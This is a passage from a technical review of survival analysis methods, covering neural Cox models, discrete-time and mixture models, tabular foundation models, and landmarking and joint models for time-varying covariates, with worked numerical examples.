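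$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\exp\bigl(g(x)\bigr).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of Cox's partial likelihood:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i:\,\delta_i=1}\log\sum_{j\in R(t_i)}\exp\bigl(g(x_j)-g(x_i)\bigr).$$

For the five patients in the earlier example, the loss is 2.30 if the network gives everyone the same output. It falls to its minimum of 2.20 if the output for the patient with diabetes corresponds to a hazard ratio of 2, the same as the Cox estimate. The network becomes useful when there are many covariates. It can learn that the first few affected lymph nodes matter most, or that a drug helps only patients with a certain mutation, without anyone adding those terms to the formula. However, DeepSurv still assumes proportional hazards.

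This flexibility makes overfitting easier. The loss keeps falling as the outputs rise for patients who died and fall for those who outlived them, so a large network can memorise its training patients and exaggerate the differences between them. For example, a network might rank new patients correctly but double every log hazard ratio, turning a true ratio of 2 into 4 and a ratio of 0.5 into 0.25. If baseline five-year survival is 0.90, the first patient's predicted risk is 34% instead of 19%, and the second's is 3% instead of 5%. The C-index is unaffected because the ranking is still correct. Penalising large outputs or stopping training early reduces the problem. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) describes a way to correct the probabilities from deep Cox models after training and reports that it improved their calibration.

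Cox-Time, which *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* introduced in 2019, also feeds time into the network:

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\exp\bigl(g(t,x)\bigr).$$

If the effect of creatinine fades over time, Cox-Time can learn this without the term $\gamma\log t$ that an analyst would have to add to a Cox model. The loss has the same form as before, with $g(t_i,x_j)-g(t_i,x_i)$ in the exponent. Evaluating it for everyone at risk at every death would take too long in a large study, so the method compares each patient who died with a small random sample of those still at risk, often just one person.

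Cox-Time still needs Breslow's estimator. Anything in the network's output that depends only on time cancels from the loss, so training reveals nothing about the baseline hazard. The estimated cumulative hazard adds up Breslow's steps, each multiplied by the patient's hazard ratio at that moment:

$$\hat H(t\mid x)=\sum_{t_i\le t}\Delta\hat H_0(t_i)\exp\bigl(\hat g(t_i,x)\bigr).$$

Late in follow-up, both parts of this product are estimated from few deaths. A Cox model with constant effects can at least apply the creatinine effect estimated from early deaths to later years, while Cox-Time may estimate a change in the effect that is only chance variation among a handful of late deaths.

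### A hazard for each time interval

Another approach divides follow-up into intervals and predicts the probability of dying in each one, given survival to its start. With yearly hazards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, three-year survival is

$$S(3)=0.95\times0.90\times0.80=0.684,$$

and the risk is 31.6%.

PLANN (partial logistic artificial neural network), which Elia Biganzoli and colleagues published in 1998, takes the interval as an extra input and outputs its hazard. Nnet-survival, which Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2018) introduced in *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks*, has a separate output for each interval. Its loss for patient $i$ is

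$$\text{loss}_i=-\sum_k\bigl[y_{ik}\log h_k(x_i)+(1-y_{ik})\log\bigl(1-h_k(x_i)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where the sum covers the intervals that the patient entered and completed or died in, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the interval of death and 0 otherwise. Under the predictions above, a patient who dies in the third year had a probability of $0.95\times0.90\times0.20=0.171$ of doing so, which gives a loss of 1.77. A patient who survives all three years adds only 0.38. No patient's loss depends on anyone else's, so the network can train on small batches without approximating the risk set.

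When a patient is censored partway through an interval, Nnet-survival counts the interval as survived if she left follow-up in its second half and ignores it if she left in the first half. With yearly intervals, a patient who leaves after 2.7 years counts as a three-year survivor, and one who leaves after 2.3 years counts as a two-year survivor. Ignoring every partial interval would make the survival estimates too low.

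In the flexible version of Nnet-survival, the baseline hazard and every covariate's effect can differ between intervals. For small datasets, Gensheimer and Narasimhan offer a version that keeps proportional hazards. It raises the baseline probability of surviving each interval to the power of the patient's hazard ratio, as in Cox regression.

The choice of intervals affects reliability. If 12 of 100 patients die in the first year after an operation, eight of them in the first month, a model with yearly intervals can get the 12% right. But spreading that risk evenly over the year gives a first-month risk of about 1% instead of 8%. Narrower intervals would show the early peak, but each would contain fewer deaths. Islam, Turgeon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Case-Base Neural Network* that intervals with few or no events can make training unstable.

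A common compromise is to make intervals wider later on, so that each contains about the same number of deaths. Pham, Cotugno and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction*, try 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 intervals and choose the largest number that leaves at least five events in each interval. The lung cancer study by Lei and colleagues had 96 deaths, so this rule would allow only ten intervals. Gensheimer and Narasimhan used 15 to 40 intervals in most experiments and found that performance depended little on the exact cut points. However, their experiment on interval width measured only the C-index, which would not change if the model misplaced an early peak in risk but ranked patients the same way.

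When few patients remain in late follow-up, hazard estimates are imprecise even if the intervals are well chosen. If 20 patients reach the last interval and two of them die, the estimated hazard is 10%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 32%. The network may produce a more stable estimate by applying patterns learned from earlier intervals, but this helps only if those patterns still hold.

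### A probability for each interval, and a loss for ranking

DeepHit, which Changhee Lee and colleagues published in 2018, predicts the probability, from the start of follow-up, of dying in each interval. In the example, the predictions would become 5%, $0.95\times0.10=9.5\%$ and $0.95\times0.90\times0.20=17.1\%$, leaving a 68.4% probability of survival beyond year three. Like Nnet-survival, DeepHit assumes neither proportional hazards nor a particular baseline. It can also handle competing risks by giving each type of event its own set of probabilities.

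Its loss has two parts. For a single type of event, *Tackling Small Sample Survival Analysis via Transfer Learning* (2025) defines it as $\alpha L_{\text{fit}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{rank}}$, with

$$L_{\text{fit}}=-\sum_i\bigl[\delta_i\log p_{k_i}(x_i)+(1-\delta_i)\log\hat S(t_i\mid x_i)\bigr],$$

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{\substack{i,j:\ \delta_i=1,\\ t_i<t_j}}\exp\left(\frac{\hat S(t_i\mid x_i)-\hat S(t_i\mid x_j)}{\sigma}\right).$$

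Here $p_{k_i}$ is the predicted probability that patient $i$ would die in the interval in which they did die. $L_{\text{fit}}$ is the usual likelihood for censored data. $L_{\text{rank}}$ is small when patients who die have much lower predicted survival at their time of death than patients who live longer. Antolini's C-index measures something similar.

The ranking term can distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose two patients have true three-year survival probabilities of 60% and 70%, and the first dies at three years while the second survives longer. With $\sigma=0.1$, correct predictions give this pair a ranking loss of $e^{-1}=0.37$. Predictions of 40% and 90% would reduce the loss to $e^{-5}=0.007$, although each is wrong by 20 percentage points. $L_{\text{fit}}$ penalises such errors, so the amount of distortion depends on $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, which the analyst chooses.

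*Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) attributes DeepHit's poor calibration partly to the ranking term. Another cause is that the DeepHit version in that study forced every patient's survival probability to zero at the last time point. In the three-year example, this would move the 68.4% of probability that belongs to later years into the first three, making the predicted risks far too high. Adding an open-ended interval for survival beyond the last time point avoids this error.

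Training a network to rank patients doesn't always make its probabilities worse. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) used Breslow's estimator to convert the outputs of networks trained with a pure ranking loss into survival curves. The resulting integrated Brier scores were comparable to those of networks trained with likelihood losses. A loss that combined ranking with likelihood gave the worst scores on the tabular and pathology data. One plausible explanation is that Breslow's estimator uses the observed deaths to set the overall level of risk, whereas a combined loss requires the same outputs to serve as both rankings and probabilities.

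### Smooth hazards without intervals

Case-base neural networks learn to distinguish moments of death from other moments in follow-up, so they don't need to divide time into intervals. Islam and colleagues collect every moment at which a patient died and randomly sample 100 times as many moments from the whole of follow-up. The network receives the covariates and the time of each moment and estimates the probability that it is a moment of death. Its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, which Nnet-survival also applies to each interval.

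These probabilities depend on how many random moments were drawn, so they need converting into hazards. If $b$ is the number of random moments and $B$ the total follow-up time of all patients, then

$$h(t\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{death}\mid t,x)}{1-P(\text{death}\mid t,x)}\times\frac{b}{B}.$$

For example, 1,000 patients with 4,000 patient-years of follow-up and 200 deaths would require 20,000 random moments, or five per patient-year. Using this sample instead of every moment loses only about 1% of the information. If the network gives odds of 0.02 for a patient at year three, her hazard at that time is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 per year. Adding up the hazard over small time steps gives her risk.

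Because time is an input, the network can learn effects that vary over time and a baseline hazard of any smooth shape. How closely the fitted hazard follows the data depends on the number of layers and the strength of the penalties. A network that is too flexible can overfit the hazard, as a spline with too many knots can.

Boulitsakis Logothetis, Wood and Liò (2026), in *KAPLAN*, use a different network that also outputs a smooth hazard but trains on all of the follow-up time, with the loss

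$$\text{loss}_i=H(t_i\mid x_i)-\delta_i\log h(t_i\mid x_i).$$

The first term penalises a high hazard while the patient is alive, and the second rewards a high hazard at the moment of death. With a single layer, the logarithm of the hazard is a sum of separate curves for time and for each covariate, which is a proportional hazards model with splines. A second layer combines time and covariates before the final sum, which allows interactions and time-varying effects. The analyst can add layers and check whether dropping Cox's assumptions improves the predictions.

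### Mixtures of standard curves

Deep Survival Machines, which Chirag Nagpal and colleagues published in 2021, stay closer to the Weibull model. Each patient's survival curve is a weighted average of a few Weibull or log-normal curves:

$$\hat S(t\mid x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m(x)\,S_m(t\mid x),$$

where the weights $w_m$ add up to one. The network sets the weights and adjusts the curves for each patient, and training maximises an approximation to the likelihood for censored data.

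A mixture can have a hazard shape that none of its parts has. For example, a mixture with 15% of its weight on a constant hazard of 3 per year and 85% on a rising Weibull hazard with $a=4$ and $b=6$ gives a risk of 14% in the first year, 2% in the second and 25% in the fifth, among patients alive at the start of each year. This is a bathtub shape, which a single Weibull curve cannot produce. The mixture can also extrapolate beyond the end of the study, but as with a single Weibull curve, the results depend on the chosen equation. With too few curves the model can miss a peak, and with too many it can overfit.

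### Tuning and random seeds

Training does not determine all of a network's settings, such as the number of layers, the penalties and when to stop training. In *SurvICL*, Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) tuned eight settings for DeepHit but only one for Cox regression, the strength of a ridge penalty. Analysts usually choose the settings that perform best on patients held back from training. In a study with 96 deaths, holding out a fifth of the patients for testing and a fifth of the rest for tuning leaves only about 15 deaths for comparing settings, so chance may strongly affect which are chosen.

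The measure used for tuning matters too. Alberge and colleagues chose settings by the integrated Brier score, which takes the predicted probabilities into account. Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues tuned all their models to maximise Antolini's C-index. Tuning this way can favour settings that separate patients well but exaggerate their risks.

Two training runs of a neural network can give one patient different risks, even with the same data and settings. Cox's partial likelihood normally has a single maximum, so every run ends with the same coefficients. A network's loss can have many low points, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 training runs on the same 500 simulated patients. The predictions for a patient with a true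 risk of 38% varied with the random seed alone, although the models performed similarly overall. The instability decreased with more training data. The experiment used yes-or-no outcomes instead of survival times, but the same mechanism applies to neural survival models.

### Tabular foundation models

In 2026, several groups tried to avoid training a new network for every disease by using tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on a very large number of tables, usually artificial ones. An analyst gives the model a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's covariates, and the model predicts the new patient's outcome without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. It suits medicine because many medical datasets are too small to train a network from scratch.

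Most of these models predict categories or numbers and cannot represent censoring. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, Kim, Lai and Zhang (2026) handled censoring by turning each patient into several yes-or-no examples, such as whether she had died by year one or by year two. For a patient who left the study after 2.5 years, the first two answers are "no" and the later ones are missing. Leaving out the missing answers would bias the risk upwards, for the same reason that dropping censored patients does, so each known answer needs a weight.

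These weights correct for censoring in the same way as those in the Brier score. In the earlier study of 100 patients, an early death would count half as much as a late death or a five-year survivor, which again gives a risk of 40%. Kim and colleagues used the weights to recalibrate the foundation model's predictions, but the model does not use them. They estimated the weights by assuming that censoring was unrelated to the covariates, so the risks could still be biased if sicker patients leave a study earlier.

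They tested the method on 54 datasets with a median of 482 patients. The best version, which used a foundation model called MITRA, had an average C-index of 0.699, compared with 0.695 for Cox regression, and an integrated Brier score of 0.152, compared with 0.158. These differences are small. The foundation models' gains in ranking were largest with fewer than 200 training patients, but their Brier scores were then typically worse than that of the best conventional model.

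Another method keeps the foundation model fixed and trains a small survival model on its output. Pham, Cotugno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation*. On 58,329 intensive care patients from the MIMIC-IV database, the best combination reached a C-index of 0.856, compared with 0.844 for DeepSurv. The paper gives two figures for Cox regression, 0.795 and 0.820, so the size of the gain over Cox is unclear. It reports neither calibration nor Brier scores.

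The same group's later comparison on 74 datasets, *Adaptation Interfaces* (Pham and colleagues), did include the Brier score. Using the foundation model directly worked well on small datasets, while training a survival model on top of it became more useful as datasets grew. On larger datasets, adding a Cox model gave the most reliable Brier scores. Adding DeepHit did relatively better on the C-index than on the Brier score, as expected from its ranking loss.

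### Pretraining on simulated patients

*Survival In-Context* (2026), *SurvPFN* (2026) and *SurvivalPFN* by Qi, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) describe foundation models built specifically for survival analysis and pretrained on simulated patients with censored follow-up. The analyst no longer chooses a baseline hazard, but the simulations contain assumptions about it. For example, SurvPFN learned from event times that followed Weibull curves, which don't include bathtub-shaped hazards, where risk falls and later rises. Survival In-Context is also limited to ten time intervals, and changing that number requires retraining the model or interpolating between its predictions.

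SurvICL, the model that Alberge and colleagues developed, learned from more varied simulations. Their baseline hazards combine a smooth trend with one to five peaks at random times. Covariates multiply the odds of having died instead of the hazard:

$$\frac{1-S(t\mid x)}{S(t\mid x)}=e^{\eta(x)}\,\frac{1-S_0(t)}{S_0(t)}.$$

If $e^{\eta}=2$, the hazard ratio starts at 2, falls to 1.33 by the time half of the reference patients have died, and then approaches 1. The simulated effects therefore fade over time, as many real ones do. A smaller version of the model predicted better with these simulations than with proportional-hazards simulations or those used for the three earlier models.

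SurvICL outputs 999 quantiles of the survival time, such as the time by which 10% of patients like this one would have died. For the 10% quantile, a death one year before the predicted time adds 0.9 to the loss and a death one year after it adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when one death in ten comes before the predicted time. During pretraining, the loss needs no correction for censoring because the true death time is known even for patients whose simulated follow-up ended early. On new data, however, the model's ability to correct for censoring is limited by how well the simulations prepared it.

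### Tests against Cox regression

The review *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in the first results for these models, Survival In-Context and SurvivalPFN both achieved top performance against a wide variety of conventional models. In a larger comparison published in October 2026, however, Alberge and colleagues tested SurvICL and 20 other methods on 63 datasets that they had not used to develop SurvICL. SurvICL won 82.9% of its head-to-head comparisons on the integrated Brier score, and Cox regression came second with 71.3%. Survival In-Context, SurvPFN, SurvivalPFN and the method of Kim and colleagues all ranked below Cox regression.

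SurvICL's lead over Cox regression was statistically significant across all 63 datasets together, but not among those with fewer than 1,000 subjects, where SurvICL won 84.9% of its comparisons and Cox won 77.2%. SurvivalBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, had the best Brier scores on larger datasets. Win rates measure how often a method was better, but not by how much, so they can't be used to judge whether patients' estimated risks would change noticeably. The comparison also used Cox regression without tuned splines, interactions or time-varying effects, and some of the datasets came from economics and engineering.

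On calibration, Cox regression did slightly better than SurvICL, with an average rank of 5.0 against 6.0 (lower is better). The test compared each model's average predicted survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve of the test patients. It favours Cox regression because of Breslow's estimator and, like D-calibration, can miss errors that cancel out between groups of patients. SurvICL's developers ran the comparison themselves, so other researchers also need to repeat it, especially since the earlier models' favourable results did not hold up. SurvICL currently cannot account for competing risks or use a new creatinine value from a later visit.

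## How can a model use measurements that change over time?

Doctors measure the creatinine of a patient with kidney disease many times, and a model that uses only the first value leaves out most of this information. Cox regression can easily learn from patients whose measurements changed during follow-up. Predicting a new patient's risk is harder because nobody knows how her measurements will change. The statistical and neural methods differ mainly in how they deal with these unknown future values.

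### Splitting follow-up into intervals

Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, describe a patient with creatinine levels of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2 mg/dl on days 0, 90 and 120, who died on day 185. To fit a Cox model, an analyst starts a new row of data at each measurement:

| Start (day) | End (day) | Creatinine (mg/dl) | Death at end of interval |
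|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.9 | No |
| 90 | 120 | 1.5 | No |
| 120 | 185 | 1.2 | Yes |

At each death, the partial likelihood compares the current creatinine of the patient who died with that of everyone else at risk. If someone else dies on day 100, this patient enters the comparison with a level of 1.5. Only one of the patient's rows applies at any moment, so the patient counts only once in each comparison. Lu and He (2026), in *Predictive Performance of Statistical and Machine Learning Survival Models with Time-Dependent Covariates*, call the rows pseudo-subjects and use the same format for survival trees.

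The covariates in a row must not use any information from after the row's start. Drawing a straight line between the first two creatinine measurements, 0.9 and 1.5, breaks this rule because it uses the second value before it was measured. The line gives 1.2 on day 45, which looks more realistic than 0.9, but an analyst can draw it only for patients who lived long enough to have another test.

Breaking this rule can make an effect appear where none exists. Therneau and colleagues used data on patients with advanced lung cancer, imagined monthly visits for up to a year, and randomly labelled 5% of the patients at each visit as having responded to treatment. When they compared patients who had ever "responded" with those who had not, the hazards differed by a factor of 1.9, with a p-value below 0.001, because patients who lived longer had more visits at which they could receive the label. The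 correct covariate starts at 0 for every patient and changes to 1 only when the response occurs.

A 1981 breast cancer analysis made a similar mistake by grouping patients according to how much of their planned chemotherapy they eventually received. Patients who died early could not complete treatment, so low doses appeared deadly. According to Therneau and colleagues, this false result harmed patients because it could encourage doctors to delay dose reductions that toxic side effects made necessary.

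### From a current hazard to a future risk

With a time-varying covariate $x(t)$, the Cox model becomes $h(t)=h_0(t)\exp(\beta x(t))$. A patient who is alive at time $s$ survives another $w$ years with probability

$$\exp\left(-\int_s^{s+w}h_0(t)\exp\bigl(\beta x(t)\bigr)\,dt\right).$$

The integral requires future covariate values, so Putter and van Houwelingen's *Landmarking 2.0* (2021) describes such a model as helpful for understanding biology but "useless in predicting the future".

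Suppose a patient's hazard is now 0.05 per year. If her marker does not change, her cumulative hazard over two years is 0.10 and her risk is 9.5%. If the marker worsens after one year and doubles the hazard, the cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the risk is 13.9%. If both courses are equally likely, her risk is the average, 11.7%. The Cox model gives the hazard along each course, but not how likely each course is.

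To predict survival from a Cox model with a covariate that changes over time, users of the standard R package must enter the covariate's whole path through time. The package's manual, R Documentation's *Compute a Survival Curve from a Cox model*, warns that it is very easy to create a senseless prediction.

### External covariates and covariates that the illness generates

Some covariates change over time in ways that the patient's illness or death does not influence. These are called external covariates. Age is one example. A patient who is 60 today will be 62 in two years if she is alive, so an analyst can enter her age in advance. Air pollution is also external. Next year's level is unknown, but a forecast of it doesn't depend on whether this patient survives.

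Internal covariates come from the patient's own body or behaviour. *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* gives blood pressure readings during follow-up as an example, and creatinine is another. A creatinine value from day 150 shows that the patient was alive that day, so given that value, the probability of surviving to day 150 is 1, whatever the hazard before then. The usual formula $S(t)=\exp(-H(t))$ therefore no longer gives a survival probability when an analyst plugs in the recorded course of an internal covariate. *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data* makes the same point about tumour progression. Most of the repeated measurements that interest doctors are internal, so updating risks requires more than extending the Cox formula.

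### Landmarking

Landmarking avoids describing the marker's course at all. To estimate the risk of death within $w$ years of a landmark time $s$, an analyst selects the patients who are alive and under observation at $s$. The analyst summarises each patient's measurements up to $s$, usually by the latest value, and ends everyone's follow-up at $s+w$. An ordinary Cox model for these patients, with a baseline from Breslow's estimator, then gives the risk:

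$$h(t\mid x(s))=h_{0,s}(t)\exp\bigl(\beta_s x(s)\bigr),\qquad s<t\le s+w.$$

The covariate stays fixed at its landmark value, so the model can estimate a new patient's risk without future measurements. The earlier patients' markers did change after the landmark, and their deaths reflect those changes. If the hazard later doubled for half of the patients with a given value, as in the example above, the model would estimate a risk of about 11.7% without anyone specifying the two courses.

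The table applies three landmarks to the patient with three creatinine measurements, each with a horizon of 60 days.

| Landmark | Latest creatinine | Age of the measurement | Outcome within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 0.9 | 60 days | Alive |
| Day 100 | 1.5 | 10 days | Alive |
| Day 150 | 1.2 | 30 days | Died |

A patient's latest measurement may be out of date. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient who is alive at year five but was last measured at year three. Landmarking treats the two-year-old value as current. Analysts can add the measurement's age or the marker's recent slope to the model, but even a new measurement becomes less informative as time passes. Its effect on the hazard therefore tends to weaken after the landmark, which violates proportional hazards.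 Ending follow-up at $s+w$ limits the resulting error, especially if $w$ is short.

Landmarking also assumes that the timing of visits is unrelated to the marker and to survival. Rizopoulos and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since doctors ask patients to return sooner when their results worsen. Each landmark also needs its own model, and later models are fitted to fewer patients. Because the models are separate, those for years three and four may describe the disease's progression in inconsistent ways.

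A landmark supermodel reduces the last two problems by stacking the datasets for many landmarks and fitting one model to all of them. Hans van Houwelingen and Hein Putter proposed this approach, according to *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis* (de Swart, Loog and Krijthe, 2025). The creatinine patient would contribute all three rows of the table. The effect of the latest value can change gradually with the landmark time, for example as $\beta_s=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$, so the estimate at each landmark also uses data from neighbouring ones. This requires an assumption about how smoothly the effects change. Three rows from one patient also carry less information than rows from three patients, and the confidence intervals will be too narrow if the analyst doesn't account for this.

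### Joint models

A joint model describes the marker's course and the hazard together. In a simple version, the true marker level of patient $i$ follows a straight line, and the hazard depends on that level:

$$m_i(t)=a_i+b_i t,\qquad h_i(t)=h_0(t)\exp\bigl(\beta m_i(t)\bigr).$$

Each measurement equals $m_i(t)$ plus a random error. The starting levels $a_i$ and slopes $b_i$ follow a normal distribution across patients. Because the analyst fits both formulas at once, a patient's time of death also provides information about her slope.

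Rizopoulos and colleagues describe how to predict a new patient's survival from such a model. A computer draws plausible values for the model's parameters, then a plausible line for the patient, given her measurements so far and the fact that she is still alive. For that line, it divides her probability of surviving to $s+w$ by her probability of surviving to $s$. It repeats this many times, and the average is her predicted survival probability. This is the same calculation as averaging the 9.5% and 13.9% risks, but with thousands of possible courses and probabilities estimated from data. The model defines the line $m_i(t)$ whether or not the patient lives to have it measured, which avoids the difficulty with internal covariates.

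For the patient without a measurement since year three, a joint model extrapolates to year five from her earlier measurements and from what happened to other patients with similar early values. It also makes weaker assumptions about visits than landmarking does. It allows doctors to schedule the next visit based on earlier results, but assumes that they do not rely on signs of deterioration that are missing from the data.

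Whether a marker is rising or falling can matter as much as its level. *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling* (Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima, 2018) describes two men treated with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. For about the first year and a half after treatment, their levels of PSA, a blood marker of the cancer, followed roughly the same course. A year later, one man's PSA had risen sharply while the other's was still falling. The predicted probability of recurrence was then above 70% for the first man and below 11% for the second, whichever model was used. The first man relapsed three years after treatment, and the second had not relapsed after 13 years.

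The main weakness of joint models is that they can assume the wrong course for a measurement. Ferrer and colleagues simulated 500 datasets of 1,000 patients based on the prostate cancer data. The joint model predicted more accurately than landmarking when its formulas were correct, but even slight errors in the assumed course removed almost all of this advantage. PSA typically drops after radiotherapy and may then rise. When they fitted a straight line to such a course, landmarking predicted much better at years one, three and five. If a landmark model for year one fits a line to earlier measurements, that line has to hold only up to year one, whereas the joint model's line has to hold throughout follow-up.

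Prediction accuracy also depends on how the model links the marker to the hazard. When the slope of PSA affected the risk but the joint model used only its level, the squared prediction error at one landmark more than tripled. Landmark models that left out the slope also became much worse. Joint models are also hard to compute, because each additional marker adds patient-specific numbers like $a_i$ and $b_i$ to average over.

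Putter and van Houwelingen's "landmarking 2.0" lies between the two approaches. An analyst first fits a simple model of the marker and uses each patient's measurements up to $s$ to predict her average marker level at every later time, assuming she is still alive then. The analyst then fits a Cox model with this predicted course as its time-varying covariate. This avoids averaging over thousands of lines, but entering the average course into the hazard formula doesn't give quite the same result as averaging the risks. In the two-course example, the average course would multiply the hazard by 1.41 in the second year instead of by 1 or 2, giving a risk of 11.4% rather than 11.7%. Re-estimating the baseline and coefficient can make up for part of the difference. Putter and van Houwelingen expect the approximation to work well if the baseline hazard and the marker's effect aren't too large and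 the marker doesn't vary too much.

### Recurrent networks and Dynamic-DeepHit

Recurrent neural networks replace the assumed line with a summary that they learn from the data. The network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at each visit:

$$z_j=\tanh\bigl(Wy_j+Uz_{j-1}+c\bigr).$$

Here $y_j$ contains the measurements at visit $j$, $z_{j-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous visit, and $\tanh$ maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The weights $W$, $U$ and $c$ are the same at every visit, so the same network can handle patients with different numbers of visits. A second network turns the latest hidden state into a probability of the event in each future interval, given that the patient has survived so far.

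Dynamic-DeepHit (Changhee Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends DeepHit to repeated measurements. *tdCoxSNN* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the most popular neural method for dynamic prediction. Dynamic-DeepHit estimates future survival directly from the measurements so far, so it needs neither their future values nor a formula for predicting them. Like DeepHit, it divides time into intervals, and its accuracy can depend on the number of intervals.

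De Swart and colleagues trained a simpler recurrent network to predict both the event and the measurements at the next visit. Predicting the measurements encourages the hidden state to track the marker's trend. In principle, such a network can learn a course that falls and then rises, or an effect that appears only years after a measurement, without an analyst specifying it. But it has to learn from the data what a joint model assumes, which is difficult if most patients have only a few visits. It also can't distinguish a one-month gap from a one-year gap unless the inputs include the time of each visit.

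### tdCoxSNN and DeepONet

The time-dependent Cox network tdCoxSNN keeps the interval rows and the partial likelihood but replaces $\beta x(t)$ with a network's output $g(x(t))$. Zeng and colleagues designed it for an eye disease, age-related macular degeneration, and connected it to an image network so that it can use photographs of the retina from each visit. For a patient last seen at time $s$, the predicted probability of being free of the event at a later time $u$ is

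$$\hat S(u\mid s)=\exp\Bigl(-\bigl[\hat H_0(u)-\hat H_0(s)\bigr]\exp\bigl(\hat g(x(s))\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The formula needs only past measurements because it assumes that the latest one never changes. In the two-course example, it would give 9.5% instead of 11.7%. In a disease where markers tend to worsen, the predicted risks will therefore tend to be too low, and more so over longer horizons. Zeng and colleagues note that the formula matches landmarking if the baseline hazard and the covariate effects are the same at every landmark. But a landmark model estimates how the value at the landmark affects later deaths, while tdCoxSNN estimates how the value at each moment affects the hazard at that moment.

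A measurement's estimated effect can differ considerably depending on whether the model uses the first value or the current one. In data on a progressive liver disease from Therneau and colleagues, a doubling of bilirubin multiplied the hazard by about 1.9 when the model used only each patient's first value, and by about 2.4 when it used the current value. A model that learns the stronger effect and applies it to an old measurement may exaggerate the differences in risk between patients.

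In tdCoxSNN, as in most Cox models, the hazard depends on the current values of the covariates. Hu and Nan (2026), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional survival function with time-varying covariates using DeepONet*, let it depend on the entire history, which could capture the effect of total exposure to a drug or of a blood pressure reading from years ago. DeepONet consists of two networks. One takes the covariate history at a fixed set of times, with zeros in place of all future values, and the other takes the current time. Each produces a list of $p$ numbers, and the sum of their products is the logarithm of the hazard:

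$$\log h(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}B_k\bigl(\text{history up to }t\bigr)\,R_k(t).$$

The training loss is the same censored-data likelihood that KAPLAN uses. No proportional hazards assumption is necessary, and the baseline can have any shape.

DeepONet still gives only a current hazard from past data, so calculating a two-year risk requires the covariates for the next two years. Hu and Nan assume that the covariates are external and acknowledge that the survival probability is otherwise not well defined. Yet in their analysis of progression to dementia, they treat scores on a memory and thinking test and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, as external, although the disease affects both. A survival curve based on a patient's complete record shows how well the model fits a known course, not what it would have predicted at her first visit.

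Two options in the TorchSurv software have the same limitation. Monod's *Time-Varying Covariates* describes one that places a network inside the Cox formula and another that outputs the hazard directly from the current covariates and time. A more flexible network does not remove the limitation, as the comparison below shows.

| Method | Future risk from past data alone? | Measurements after the prediction |
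|---|---|---|
| Cox model with time-varying covariates | No | The user must supply them |
| Landmarking, supermodel | Yes | Outcomes of earlier patients reflect them |
| Joint model | Yes | The model averages over possible courses |
| Dynamic-DeepHit, other recurrent networks | Yes | Outcomes of earlier patients reflect them |
| tdCoxSNN | Yes | The latest value stays constant |
| DeepONet | No | The user must supply them |

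### When measurements give away the outcome

Medical records often contain measurements from shortly before a patient's death. A network trained on complete records can learn to associate very abnormal final values with imminent death, a real association but of little use for predictions made three years earlier. In simulations by De Swart and colleagues, a recurrent network trained on complete histories to predict the event made very large errors when it had to predict from the first three years of data. A network trained only to predict the next measurements still gave decent results, and so did the first network when its training histories also ended early. Testing on records that also run up to the event hides this error and makes the model look excellent.

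Complete records also include patients who died before year three, whereas a doctor making a prediction at year three sees only those who have survived that long. High creatinine at the first visit may mostly indicate aggressive disease among all patients, but among those still alive at year three, it may more often indicate a stable, long-standing condition. A model that does not separate the two groups can therefore overestimate the survivors' risk.

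Random measurement error can make a predictor's effect look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in recorded creatinine between patients is random error, the estimated log hazard ratio falls by roughly half, and a true hazard ratio of 2 looks like about 1.4. This need not harm predictions, because a noisy value is less informative. It becomes a problem when the study and the clinic measure differently. For example, a model built on the average of several careful measurements will appear more accurate than it is for a patient with a single routine test. Joint models estimate the error separately, and a two-stage version of landmarking does something similar by replacing the latest value with an estimate based on all earlier ones.

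Doctors also order tests because a patient is already deteriorating. In an extreme example from Therneau and colleagues, a covariate recording that the family had been called to a final visit would predict death very well. They have also seen datasets in which the laboratory results used to diagnose disease progression were entered a day or two before the progression itself. To check for such problems, they delay important covariates by 7 to 14 days and fit the model again. With a 14-day delay, the creatinine value of 1.5 in the first example would apply from day 104 instead of day 90. The model's results often change substantially, and a marker that predicts death only within the next week is of doubtful value.

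Even with a delay, the testing pattern still carries information. If worried doctors order more tests, a network given the visit times can use the frequency of visits as a warning sign. The sign may be valid in the hospital that supplied the data, but it would disappear if that hospital switched to monthly tests for everyone.

Records can even distort who counts as under observation. In one organ transplant study that Therneau and colleagues describe, staff stopped following patients after three years, but a state register kept adding deaths automatically. The survival curve was at 90% at three years and fell to zero by five, because the only patients with later data were those who had died.

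### Strict, super and random landmarking

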